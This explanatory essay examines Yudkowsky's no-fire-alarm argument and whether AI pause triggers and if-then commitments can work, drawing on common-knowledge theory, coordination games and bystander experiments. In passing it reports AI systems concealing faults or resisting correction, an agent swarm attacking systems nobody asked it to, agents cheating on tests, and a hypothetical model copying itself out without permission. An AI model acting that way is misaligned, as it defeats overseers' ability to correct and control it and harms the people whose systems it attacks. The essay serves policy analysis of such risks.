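# The no-fire-alarm argument and what it implies for AI pause triggers

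## The claim and the strategy it was written against

The no-fire-alarm argument is a claim about how people will respond as artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, made it in an October 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would get everyone to agree openly that the danger is near and that it is reasonable to act on it, by which he meant doing research. Nine years later, AI companies and governments are discussing whether to slow AI development, often on the assumption that people will know the right moment when it comes.

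### AGI and the worry about it

AGI here means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. There is no agreement beyond that rough idea. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and propose scoring an AI system from 0 to 100% by giving it the batteries of tests that psychologists use on people and comparing it with a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful sense.

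Part of the worry about AGI is misuse, because a system that can do an expert's work can also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The other part is control. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training can produce a system that pursues something its developers never intended, and the tests can miss it. In a weak system that is a nuisance, but a system more capable than its supervisors might conceal the fault or resist correction. Researchers use the term "alignment" for making AI systems pursue what people intend.

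Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave a recent version of the worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

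Others are much less worried. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not "really see the cause for concern" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He thought the growing share of code written by AI showed that it was a helpful tool, not that it had made a great leap. He was responding to a statement Anthropic made in June 2026, before the swarm incident, so his remark does not address the later evidence.

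### Waiting for a sign

In 2017 a common view among AI researchers was that AGI was so far off that nobody could yet do useful work on its dangers. Yudkowsky thought this was false, and he cited published research agendas that listed problems people could start on at once. But his main target was the plan this view implied. If the work is pointless today but will eventually be necessary, somebody has to notice when to start. The plan was therefore to work on other things until some event, which nobody had named, showed everyone that AGI was near and that it was time to begin.

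Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to show what was wrong with this. If astronomers established that aliens would land on Earth in thirty years, people would start thinking about the landing that same day. Someone might still argue, perhaps correctly, that most of the preparations should come later. A sensible listener would then ask for a schedule showing which tasks should start how long before the landing. Without a schedule to justify waiting, the person is putting things off and has probably not looked very hard for things to do now. Yudkowsky saw no such schedules for AGI.

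He also doubted that people who were waiting would stop waiting when the event came. Part of his evidence, given without figures, was that in MIRI's early fundraising, people who donated one year tended to donate the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning it a year later. He added what he called the law of continued failure, according to which an institution that handles a problem very badly before a shock will not suddenly handle it well afterwards. His example was the United States, which uses nine-digit Social Security numbers as passwords for bank accounts and credit applications. He thought it would not fix this after a disaster that exposed a hundred million of them. The credit bureau Equifax had disclosed a breach on that scale in September 2017, a month before the essay. The breach's aftermath had barely begun when he wrote, and one case is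 weak evidence for a general rule about institutions.

The waiting strategy has a further weakness even if the event comes and everyone agrees on what it means. By then, many people will want to work on the problem, and anyone who waited will have missed the years when one more person would have helped most.

### The claim

Yudkowsky expected that people would always be able to dispute the meaning of whatever evidence appeared, and that it would therefore never produce "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted the passage in which he predicted that people would stay in "our present epistemic state until very near the end". He thought that after each breakthrough they still would not know how many more AGI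 required. They could "either act despite that, or not act", and he thought no later event would make that choice easier.

He allowed one exception, "an actual running AGI". This exception is of little use, because an alarm has to leave time to act, and he expected no undisputed sign even two years ahead. A running AGI might not work as an alarm either, because researchers who define AGI differently could examine the same system and disagree about whether it qualified.

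### Signs, fire alarms and triggers

In a hypothetical office, several people smell burning and notice a grey haze coming from under the copying room door. Each supposes it is probably the old printer, sees that the others look calm, and goes back to work. A week later the fire bell rings. Nobody can smell anything, and most of them remember that the last few bells were drills or burnt toast, but they pick up their coats and walk down the stairs.

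The haze was far better evidence of fire than the bell. Yudkowsky remarked that he could not recall a single evacuation in his own life that had involved an actual fire. What the bell changes is the social position of the person who gets up. Anyone who leaves because of the haze is backing a private judgement and may look foolish, whereas leaving at the bell needs no defence. (People do sometimes sit through fire bells, and critics of the comparison have made use of that.)

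The haze is a sign, meaning any observable event that is evidence of danger. For AI, a sign might be a surprising test result, a leap in what AI systems can do, or an accident. People often call an accident or attack a warning shot if it does limited harm and shows that worse is possible. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) used the phrase for reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The five American state legislators who signed it thought that these reports should alarm everyone. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the separate question of whether everyone was alarmed and knew that the others were.

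The bell is a fire alarm in his sense, a public signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. It can do this even when it is poor evidence.

The office's staff handbook may also have a rule that when the bell rings, wardens clear each floor and nobody returns until the fire service agrees. This rule is a trigger, meaning a condition and a response, both fixed in advance. The condition could instead have been visible smoke in a corridor. People write a trigger while they are calm so that nobody standing in a haze has to decide what it means or whether it justifies leaving, though writing the rule doesn't ensure that anyone will follow it.

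Yudkowsky made a prediction about fire alarms and said little about triggers, but one of his thought experiments comes close to the subject. He asked readers who felt too unsure about the timing of AGI to do anything to suppose that they put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%. He then asked them to imagine that everyone else on Earth believed the same, and that everyone accepted a particular policy as the right response. If acting then feels much easier, he argued, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. The imagined world differs from the real one in what people know about each other and in having an accepted rule for what to do. A trigger is an attempt to supply that rule, but it is harder to say whether it can also supply the shared knowledge.

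### Why pause proposals depend on the answer

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown of some part of AI development, though proposals differ widely on which part. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that a developer stop training the dangerous model and others like it, hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Amodei's "pacing" is milder. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. As the Future of Life Institute recalled in its *Statement* (2026), it published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Developers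 did not heed the letter.

In 2017 a researcher who followed Yudkowsky's advice without waiting for others risked only some embarrassment. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival, so it has reason to wait until it is confident that its rivals will stop too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), noted that employees across the industry who signed a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", accepted that no single company could realistically pause alone.

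Many proposals deal with this by tying the pause to a future condition. The general form is the if-then commitment, a published promise to take a stated precaution if a stated AI capability appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer must ensure that determined users cannot extract that help and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing further development as its models approach that capability. Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this form, because people who disagree about when or whether the capability will appear can sign the same promise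 if they agree on what would follow.

Companies have made promises of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise that "we will stop development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. The reviewers counted this as a clear commitment but wanted more detail on how Meta would stop. Alaga and Schuett go further. Under their scheme, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer must pause, other developers must pause related work once they hear of it, and all of them may resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But when a pause would happen depends largely on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, and Alaga and Schuett leave that threshold open,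 calling it one of the hardest parts of their scheme to define.

"Pacing the Frontier" postpones even more. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request that the US government help build the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, printed the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and praised it for separating preparation from action, so that people who thought it too early for a slowdown could still sign. But that separation also leaves the text without a condition for when to slow down, and the signatories would have to settle one later, among themselves and with governments, while the evidence was coming in. If Yudkowsky is right, they will find it hardest to agree at that point.

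Yudkowsky holds that no sign will ever give people permission to act, so they should act without it. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who answered him in 2021, holds that concern about most dangers grows gradually and needs no alarm. Supporters of if-then commitments hold that people can agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends that idea to states, and a commenter objected that this amounts to racing to the brink hoping to be able to stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, the conditions a careful person would have written down in 2020, so companies should pause now. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable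 than people, without waiting for another warning shot. A bill in the US Congress would prohibit superintelligence permanently, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Giansiracusa gives any slowdown "zero chance" because at least one competitor would refuse.

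## What common knowledge is and when joint action needs it

Giansiracusa's doubt is about competitors. A developer could be convinced that its next model is dangerous and still keep training it because it expects a rival to keep training its own. Its decision depends on what its rivals know, what they think it knows, and so on. Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1960s and have precisely defined "common knowledge", the term Yudkowsky uses in his claim.

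### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Knowledge is private when one person has it and cannot tell whether anyone else does. It is mutual when every member of a group has it. *Common Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. Each student may still think she is the only one who knows. If someone then announces the delay to the full room, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

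According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. The book is about how people keep to arrangements such as a shared language. His definition is the endless list, which is awkward to use because nobody can check infinitely many statements.

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, found a way round this in a 1976 paper, "Agreeing to Disagree". His definition starts with a list of every way the world might be. A person's information sorts the list into groups of possibilities that she cannot tell apart. She knows a fact if it is true in every possibility in the group that contains the actual world. An event is self-evident if it cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. A fact is common knowledge when a self-evident event that guarantees it has occurred. The announcement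 in the classroom is such an event, since no student who was awake in the room could miss it. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that the two definitions are equivalent.

The muddy children puzzle, which Aaronson discusses in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, shows that the step from mutual to common knowledge can change what people do. Ann, Ben and Carl have been playing outside, and Ann and Ben have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks several times whether any of them knows that they are muddy themselves, and each time the children answer at the same time. They are honest and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

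Every child can see mud, so they all already know what the father tells them. Yet Ann and Ben both answer no to his first question and yes to his second. Ann reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and would have known from the father's remark that he was muddy. He answered no, so she must be muddy too. Ben reasons about Ann in the same way.

If the father had only asked his question, the children would have kept answering no forever. Ben's "no" would have told Ann nothing, because even if he had seen no mud, he would have had no reason to suspect there was any. Ann learned from the father's remark that Ben knew there was mud. She couldn't have known this before, because for all she knew she was clean and Ben saw two clean faces. With three muddy children, the missing knowledge is one level deeper, and they work out that they are muddy at the third question.

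### A pause game

Pausing AI development is harder than the muddy-forehead problem because a developer that pauses alone can end up worse off. Suppose a real danger has appeared and each of several developers must either pause or continue. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a single developer.

| | All the others pause | At least one other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
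| **Continue** | 3 | 2 |

Everyone does best if everyone pauses, and the worst result is to pause while a rival continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes. If all the others are pausing, a developer does best to pause, and if they are all continuing, it does best to continue. (If continuing paid 5 while the others paused, it would be the better choice whatever they did, and shared knowledge of the danger would not help.)

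Let *q* be the chance, in one developer's estimate, that all the others will pause. Pausing is then worth 4*q* on average, and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is at least as good only if 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, so *q* must be at least 2/3. The same threshold applies in the experiments in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, where two players got 150 Swedish kronor each if both cooperated, a lone cooperator got nothing, and anyone who declined to cooperate got 100.

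Now suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of noticing the danger, independently of the others, and that a developer that doesn't notice it continues. With two developers, one that notices the danger puts the chance that the other has noticed at 0.8. This is above 2/3, so both can sensibly follow the rule "pause if you notice". With three developers, one that notices needs both of the others to have noticed too, and the chance of that is 0.64, just below 2/3. With five, the chance that all four others have noticed is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41. A developer that notices therefore continues, and so do the others, even though all five may well have noticed the danger. For the rule to work, each developer would need about a 90% chance of noticing in a group of five, and about 96% in a group of ten.

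A public signal removes this multiplication. If every developer hears a siren and knows that the others hear it, *q* can be as high as 1, whether there are five developers or fifty. But *q* can also be 0 if each developer expects the rest to ignore the siren. Continuing is then still the best reply, so a public signal makes a joint pause possible but does not ensure it.

Two assumptions make the private case look worse than it may be in practice. The first is that developers notice a danger independently, but they read the same papers and hire from each other, so when one notices, the others probably have too. The second is that a single holdout ruins the pause. If a pause were worth 4 whenever at least three of the other four joined, the relevant chance would be 0.82 and private noticing would be enough for five developers. Whether one holdout would ruin a pause depends on how close behind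 the leaders it is.

### The electronic mail game

Developers without a public signal could tell each other what they have noticed, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even many messages back and forth may not work as well as a public signal. In the game, two players have to coordinate, and only one of them learns which of two situations they are in. If the situation calls for joint action, her computer automatically sends a message to the other player's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message is lost, which has a small chance of happening each time.

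The pause game's payoffs can replace Rubinstein's. In this example, the two developers are Alder and Birch, and Alder is the one that would discover a danger. There is a 50% chance that the danger exists, and one message in a hundred is lost.

If Birch receives nothing, there is a 99% chance that there is no danger, so Birch continues. Now suppose Alder has found a danger and sent its first message but received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, which had a chance of 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which had a chance of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, so Alder thinks it more likely than not that Birch has heard nothing and will continue. Alder needs a 2/3 chance that Birch will pause before it will pause itself, so it continues as well. If Birch has received one message and heard nothing since it replied, its reply probably never arrived,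 in which case Alder is continuing, so Birch continues too.

The same reasoning applies after ten confirmations or ten thousand. Both developers know of the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for thousands of levels, yet neither ever pauses. More reliable messages don't help. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all at once. Companies that hold a series of smaller meetings are in roughly this position.

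Delayed messages can prevent coordination just as lost ones can. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals who will win only if they attack together. Their messages always arrive, either at once or a moment later, but the generals have no shared clock. If each general suffers for every second he attacks alone, each waits until he is sure the other has begun, so neither ever attacks.

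### How much common belief is enough

In practice, people usually coordinate without common knowledge in Lewis's or Aumann's sense. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, explain how this is possible using the concept of common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Full common knowledge is in effect the case where *p* is 1. When people choose among a fixed number of options, and the joint action would be each person's clear best choice under common knowledge, it remains so under common *p*-belief for some *p* below 1.

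Morris and Shin calculate how far short of common knowledge a shared belief can fall and still support joint action. In their example, a general gains 1 from a joint attack and loses *M* if he attacks alone, so he needs the other to attack with probability at least *M*/(*M* + 1). The pause game has the same structure, with *M* equal to 2. A developer that pauses instead of continuing gains 1 if the others pause (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 if they do not (0 instead of 2), so common 2/3-belief in the danger is enough to make a joint pause stable. Two developers that have both privately noticed the danger hold it as common 0.8-belief, but five that have all noticed it hold it only as common 0.41-belief, which is below 2/3.

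In the electronic mail game, confirmations prevent joint action because at every stage somebody is waiting for one that has not come. If Alder instead sends a single message and nobody expects a reply, then once it arrives Birch is certain of the danger and Alder is 99% sure that Birch has heard. The danger is then common 0.99-belief, and both can pause. Morris and Shin add that generals who could commit beforehand to a rule for attacking would also succeed nearly every time, even with the same faulty system of confirmations.

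So a choice between pausing and continuing doesn't require full common knowledge. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024) accepts arguments that ordinary people may never have strict common knowledge, and attributes it to ideally rational beings instead. By that standard, even a fire bell doesn't produce common knowledge, since someone in the building may not hear it. Yudkowsky's prediction is more interesting and easier to defend if it means that no sign will produce enough common belief for the decision in question.

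The threshold then depends on how much a developer loses by pausing alone. If a developer that paused alone got 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and five developers with their 0.41 could pause without any public signal. Insurance, government support or a smaller first step might all have that effect. For two developers, Morris and Shin show that once the threshold is below one half, joint action is possible under any system of messages, provided that both were confident enough of the danger to begin with.

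The weaker standard fails for some decisions. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals, now retired, who want to meet somewhere along a street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather and the other has a very accurate forecast. If they may choose any point along the street, and each wants to be as near as possible to the other, each moves his choice towards where the other might have gone by mistake. The only stable plan is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. By analogy, developers may find it easier to coordinate on a plain choice between stopping and continuing than on a sliding scale in which each slows down in proportion to its reading of the evidence.

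### What people do in experiments

The analysis so far describes players who calculate. Kyle Thomas, a Harvard graduate student, and several colleagues including the psychologist Steven Pinker tested whether ordinary people respond to the difference between mutual and common knowledge. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. The buns would pay only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only if the price of hot dogs was high enough.

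The experimenters varied how news of the price spread. Some participants heard it from a messenger who had not told the butcher. Others learned that the messenger had also told the butcher, but that the butcher did not know the baker had heard. A third group learned that the butcher knew the baker would hear the price, but that the butcher did not know the baker would be told the butcher had heard it. The last group heard the price over a public loudspeaker.

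About 10% of participants with private knowledge made the buns, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge and about 90% of those who heard the loudspeaker. A report on the study reposted by the blog New Savanna (2015) gives overall rates of about 15%, 50% and 85%, which show the same pattern. Thomas and colleagues (2014) concluded in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that justifies taking a risk on a partner.

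Still, nearly half of the participants took the risk on shared knowledge alone. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found an even stronger tendency in three experiments with 802 participants. People playing a two-person game tried to coordinate with only a few levels of shared knowledge, even when the penalty for failing was huge. This is some evidence against the idea that groups won't act until they have common knowledge, although a person who acts first can still end up acting alone.

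Nobody can hold an endless list of beliefs in mind, so people must recognise common knowledge by some shortcut. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, proposed that they do it by noticing that an event is public. An event can be obvious to everyone without being public. If the residents of an apartment building each peer through a gap in the curtains at a vandal in the courtyard, they all see him, but none of them knows that the others do.

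In one of their studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two library guards who saw a student spill coffee. The researchers then asked whether a belief with eighteen layers of "she knows that I know" was justified, using a sentence too long for anyone to follow. Agreement was 89.5% when the guards had stood in the open and seen each other looking, and 17.5% when they had watched from separate aisles, out of each other's sight. If everyone had reasoned perfectly, the figures would have been 100% and 0%, so some participants inferred common knowledge where there was none. The samples were small and the scenes trivial, but the main effect was very large.

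The podcast Mindscape introduced Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, as an account of how common knowledge, or its absence, explains money, power and much of what people leave unsaid. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pinker added that people often coordinate without literal common knowledge by settling on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. His example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, which he remembered as happening at midnight on New Year's Eve in 1969, a natural focal point. The switch actually happened on an ordinary Sunday in September 1967, which the government had made a focal point by spending years telling everyone about it.

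### Knowing that something happened and agreeing what it means

The loudspeaker in the bakery experiment announced a price, which had only one meaning for the baker and the butcher. A sign of dangerous AI is seldom so clear. Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model copied itself to an outside computer without permission. Within a day, everyone in the industry has read the result and knows that the others have read it. The result is then common knowledge. Whether it shows a danger serious enough to justify a pause is a separate question, and the outcome of the pause game depends on that question.

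Suppose each of five developers has an 80% chance of judging the result serious, independently of the others. A developer that judges it serious then puts the chance that all four others agree at about 41%, the same as when each had to notice the danger for itself. Publishing the result made it common knowledge, but not the developers' judgements of it, so the obstacle to a pause remains. The developers could announce their judgements too, but each would have to believe the others' announcements, and a company with a product to sell has reasons to understate a danger.

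Drivers know what a red light means because they learned it before they reached the junction. Lewis's conventions work this way. The event and its meaning are both common knowledge, and people must settle the meaning beforehand.

### What lasting disagreement implies

The disagreement about meaning might fade as people compare notes. A theorem in Aumann's 1976 paper gives conditions under which two people must agree. Suppose they start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on whatever each learns. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have learned quite different things.

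The proof starts from the two opinions being common knowledge, which means there is a self-evident event throughout which the first person's probability is *a* and the second's is *b*, whatever else each of them has seen. The first person's average probability over that event is therefore *a*, and this average must equal the probability that both people would originally have assigned given the event alone. The same reasoning applies to *b*, so *a* equals *b*.

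The theorem does not depend on perfect common knowledge. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that when the two fall somewhat short of it, the difference between their opinions is still limited. If their opinions are common 0.9-belief, for instance, they differ by at most ten percentage points.

Researchers have openly disagreed about the danger of AI for years, and by far more than ten points, which could not happen if the theorem's assumptions held. Different evidence cannot fully explain the disagreement, because a well-informed person's opinion is itself evidence and should change the listener's estimate. Either the two sides started from different probabilities, do not reason as the theorem requires, or do not take each other's stated opinions at face value. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), used the result to ask whether such disagreements are honest,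 while granting that it rests on many strong assumptions. The theorem does not show which assumption has failed or which side is right.

People can see the same public sign and still disagree about the danger simply because they started with different estimates. Suppose one researcher initially puts the chance of serious danger at 50% and another at 2%, and both agree that a certain test result is five times as likely if the danger is real. The result raises their estimates to 83% and 9%. Two more independent results of the same strength would raise them to 99% and 72%, so evidence can narrow the gap when people agree on how strong it is. If the second researcher instead thinks such results are just as likely without any danger, her estimate stays at 2% however many arrive.

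The parties to a joint pause don't have to agree on the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 9% may want to pause as much as someone who puts it at 83%, provided the others pause too. Disagreement prevents a joint pause when it is so wide that one party would rather continue even if the others paused, or when each party hears the others' public doubts and concludes that they won't stop.

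## Why groups ignore smoke and what a fire alarm changes

Developers can also misread their rivals' silence. If every company keeps its worries to itself and takes the others' silence for confidence, all of them may continue even though none feels safe. Yudkowsky thought people were responding to the approach of AGI in much the same way. His main evidence was a 1968 psychology experiment in which people went on answering a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. He used it to explain why people fail to act on a warning sign and how a fire alarm changes that.

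### The smoke experiment

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) described what people did when white smoke came through a vent into the room where they were working. Some participants sat alone, and others sat with two actors whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke. Another eight groups each had three real participants, none of whom knew about the smoke in advance.

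Three-quarters of the people who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with one of the ten who sat with the actors. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of real participants, or 38%.

A group of three should be more likely to report smoke than one person, because any of its members can do it. If each member had acted independently and as people did alone, the chance that all three would stay in their seats would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%. Someone should therefore have reported the smoke in more than 98% of the groups. The small sample can't explain a shortfall this large, because even if the true rate for people alone were only 50%, about seven of the eight groups should have reported the smoke.

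The groups were also slow. Only one of their 24 members reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only two more did so before the experiment ended. People who sat alone generally reported it within those four minutes. In the groups that never reported it, the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough. (The figure of three people out of 24 exaggerates how reluctant each person was, because once one member of a group has gone for help the other two have no need to.)

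Afterwards, the participants who had stayed in the room all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour. Several thought it was smog that the experimenters had let in to simulate a city. Two people from different groups believed it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this did not bother them. Almost all claimed they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room, though the results show that the presence of others made a very large difference.

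### Embarrassment and misread calm

Grace (2021) calls the kind of explanation Yudkowsky relied on "fear shame". People expect others to think less of them for looking frightened, so they react less to a possible danger when somebody is watching. The effect compounds in a group, because each person sees the others underreacting, infers that the danger is smaller than it seemed, and then underreacts even to that smaller danger.

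Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that when people cannot tell what an event means, they look at how others are reacting. If the others seem relaxed, they conclude that the event is harmless and stay because they no longer see a reason to leave. This explanation doesn't require them to fear embarrassment.

People in a group can underestimate a danger when they hide their own alarm but take everyone else's calm as sincere. Suppose a woman notices smoke and puts the chance of a fire at 40%. She assumes that each of her two companions, reacting independently, would look calm half the time if there were a fire and always if there were none. Both look calm, so she lowers her estimate to 14%. But suppose her companions also hide their alarm, so that each would look calm nine times in ten even during a fire. Their calm is then weak evidence, and she should lower her estimate only to 35%.

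Participants who called the smoke steam or smog fit the misread-calm explanation better than the fear-shame one, because people who were only hiding their fear should have believed there was a fire. Their reports are unreliable, however, because they also denied that their companions had affected them. Grace points out that someone who does not want to look frightened may talk herself into believing in steam. She also discusses a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which not everyone in a group looks relaxed. One woman said afterwards, "I was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else", and added that she had needed prodding, which is consistent with both explanations.

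A different experiment suggests that neither explanation is complete. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Some believed they were the only listener, and others believed that one or four people they couldn't see were also listening. Those who thought others were listening were slower to report the seizure, even though they couldn't misread anyone's calm face and nobody could watch them. Darley and Latané concluded that people feel less responsible when others could act instead. People in the smoke room may also have felt less responsible, although everyone there was breathing the smoke. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) suggest another possibility, that the presence of others increases a bystander's distress and some people then freeze or turn away by reflex, depending on their personality.

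Grace only tentatively accepts fear shame. She lists things she finds hard to do in front of others even though nobody would think she was frightened, such as wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation. She expects it would feel much the same to walk out of a room because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling past the window. People may dislike standing out, and looking frightened may be only one way of standing out.

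She also asks whether the groups made a mistake at all. There was no fire, and three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence together than one person does. Perhaps people worry too much when they are alone, and company corrects them, so we shouldn't assume that the lone participants were the sensible ones. But reporting the smoke would have taken only a short walk, which was worth it to check on something that was making everyone cough.

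### What pluralistic ignorance adds

Yudkowsky wrote that this and other experiments seemed to have identified the cause as pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. This explains how a whole group can stay passive even when no one in it is indifferent. Each member sees that the others look calm, feels reassured, and so looks calm too.

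The smoke experiment is weaker evidence for this than Yudkowsky suggested. The 10% figure comes from the version with actors, who had no hidden worries for the participant to misjudge, so it shows only that people follow calm companions. The groups of real participants could have been in pluralistic ignorance, but they reported that they did not believe there was a fire. At most, they were privately uneasy and mistook each other's composure for confidence.

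Yudkowsky's remedy, common knowledge, also doesn't match this diagnosis. People in a state of pluralistic ignorance lack even mutual knowledge, because they don't know that the others are worried too. One person who says "that smells like smoke to me" may be enough to fix that, and nobody needs to know whether the others know that everyone is worried. Common knowledge matters more when people stand to lose a lot by acting alone, as in the pause game, but a person loses little by leaving a smoky room alone. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people misjudge each other more than it supports the idea that they need common knowledge before they can act.

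### Clear emergencies and street fights

Psychologists have since studied how the presence of other people affects helping in many kinds of emergency. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that it reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If reporting smoke is like other kinds of helping, an effect of that size would lower the share of people who reported it from 75% when alone to roughly 63% in company, a much smaller drop than in the smoke experiment.

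The presence of other bystanders had less effect on whether people helped when the situation seemed dangerous, and when the others were genuine participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. An earlier experiment by Fischer, described by the British Psychological Society, also found that company mattered less when the danger was greater. In that experiment, a man became violent and participants could go to help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help.

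Real emergencies also differ from laboratory ones. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The incidents ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, with an average of about 16 bystanders. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

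More than three-quarters of the bystanders still did nothing, which is compatible with company making each person less willing to act. Even if each of sixteen people has only a one-in-four chance of stepping in, at least one almost certainly will. The smoke experiment remains more troubling because groups did worse than a single person. A likely reason for the difference is that people can recognize a fight without checking how others react.

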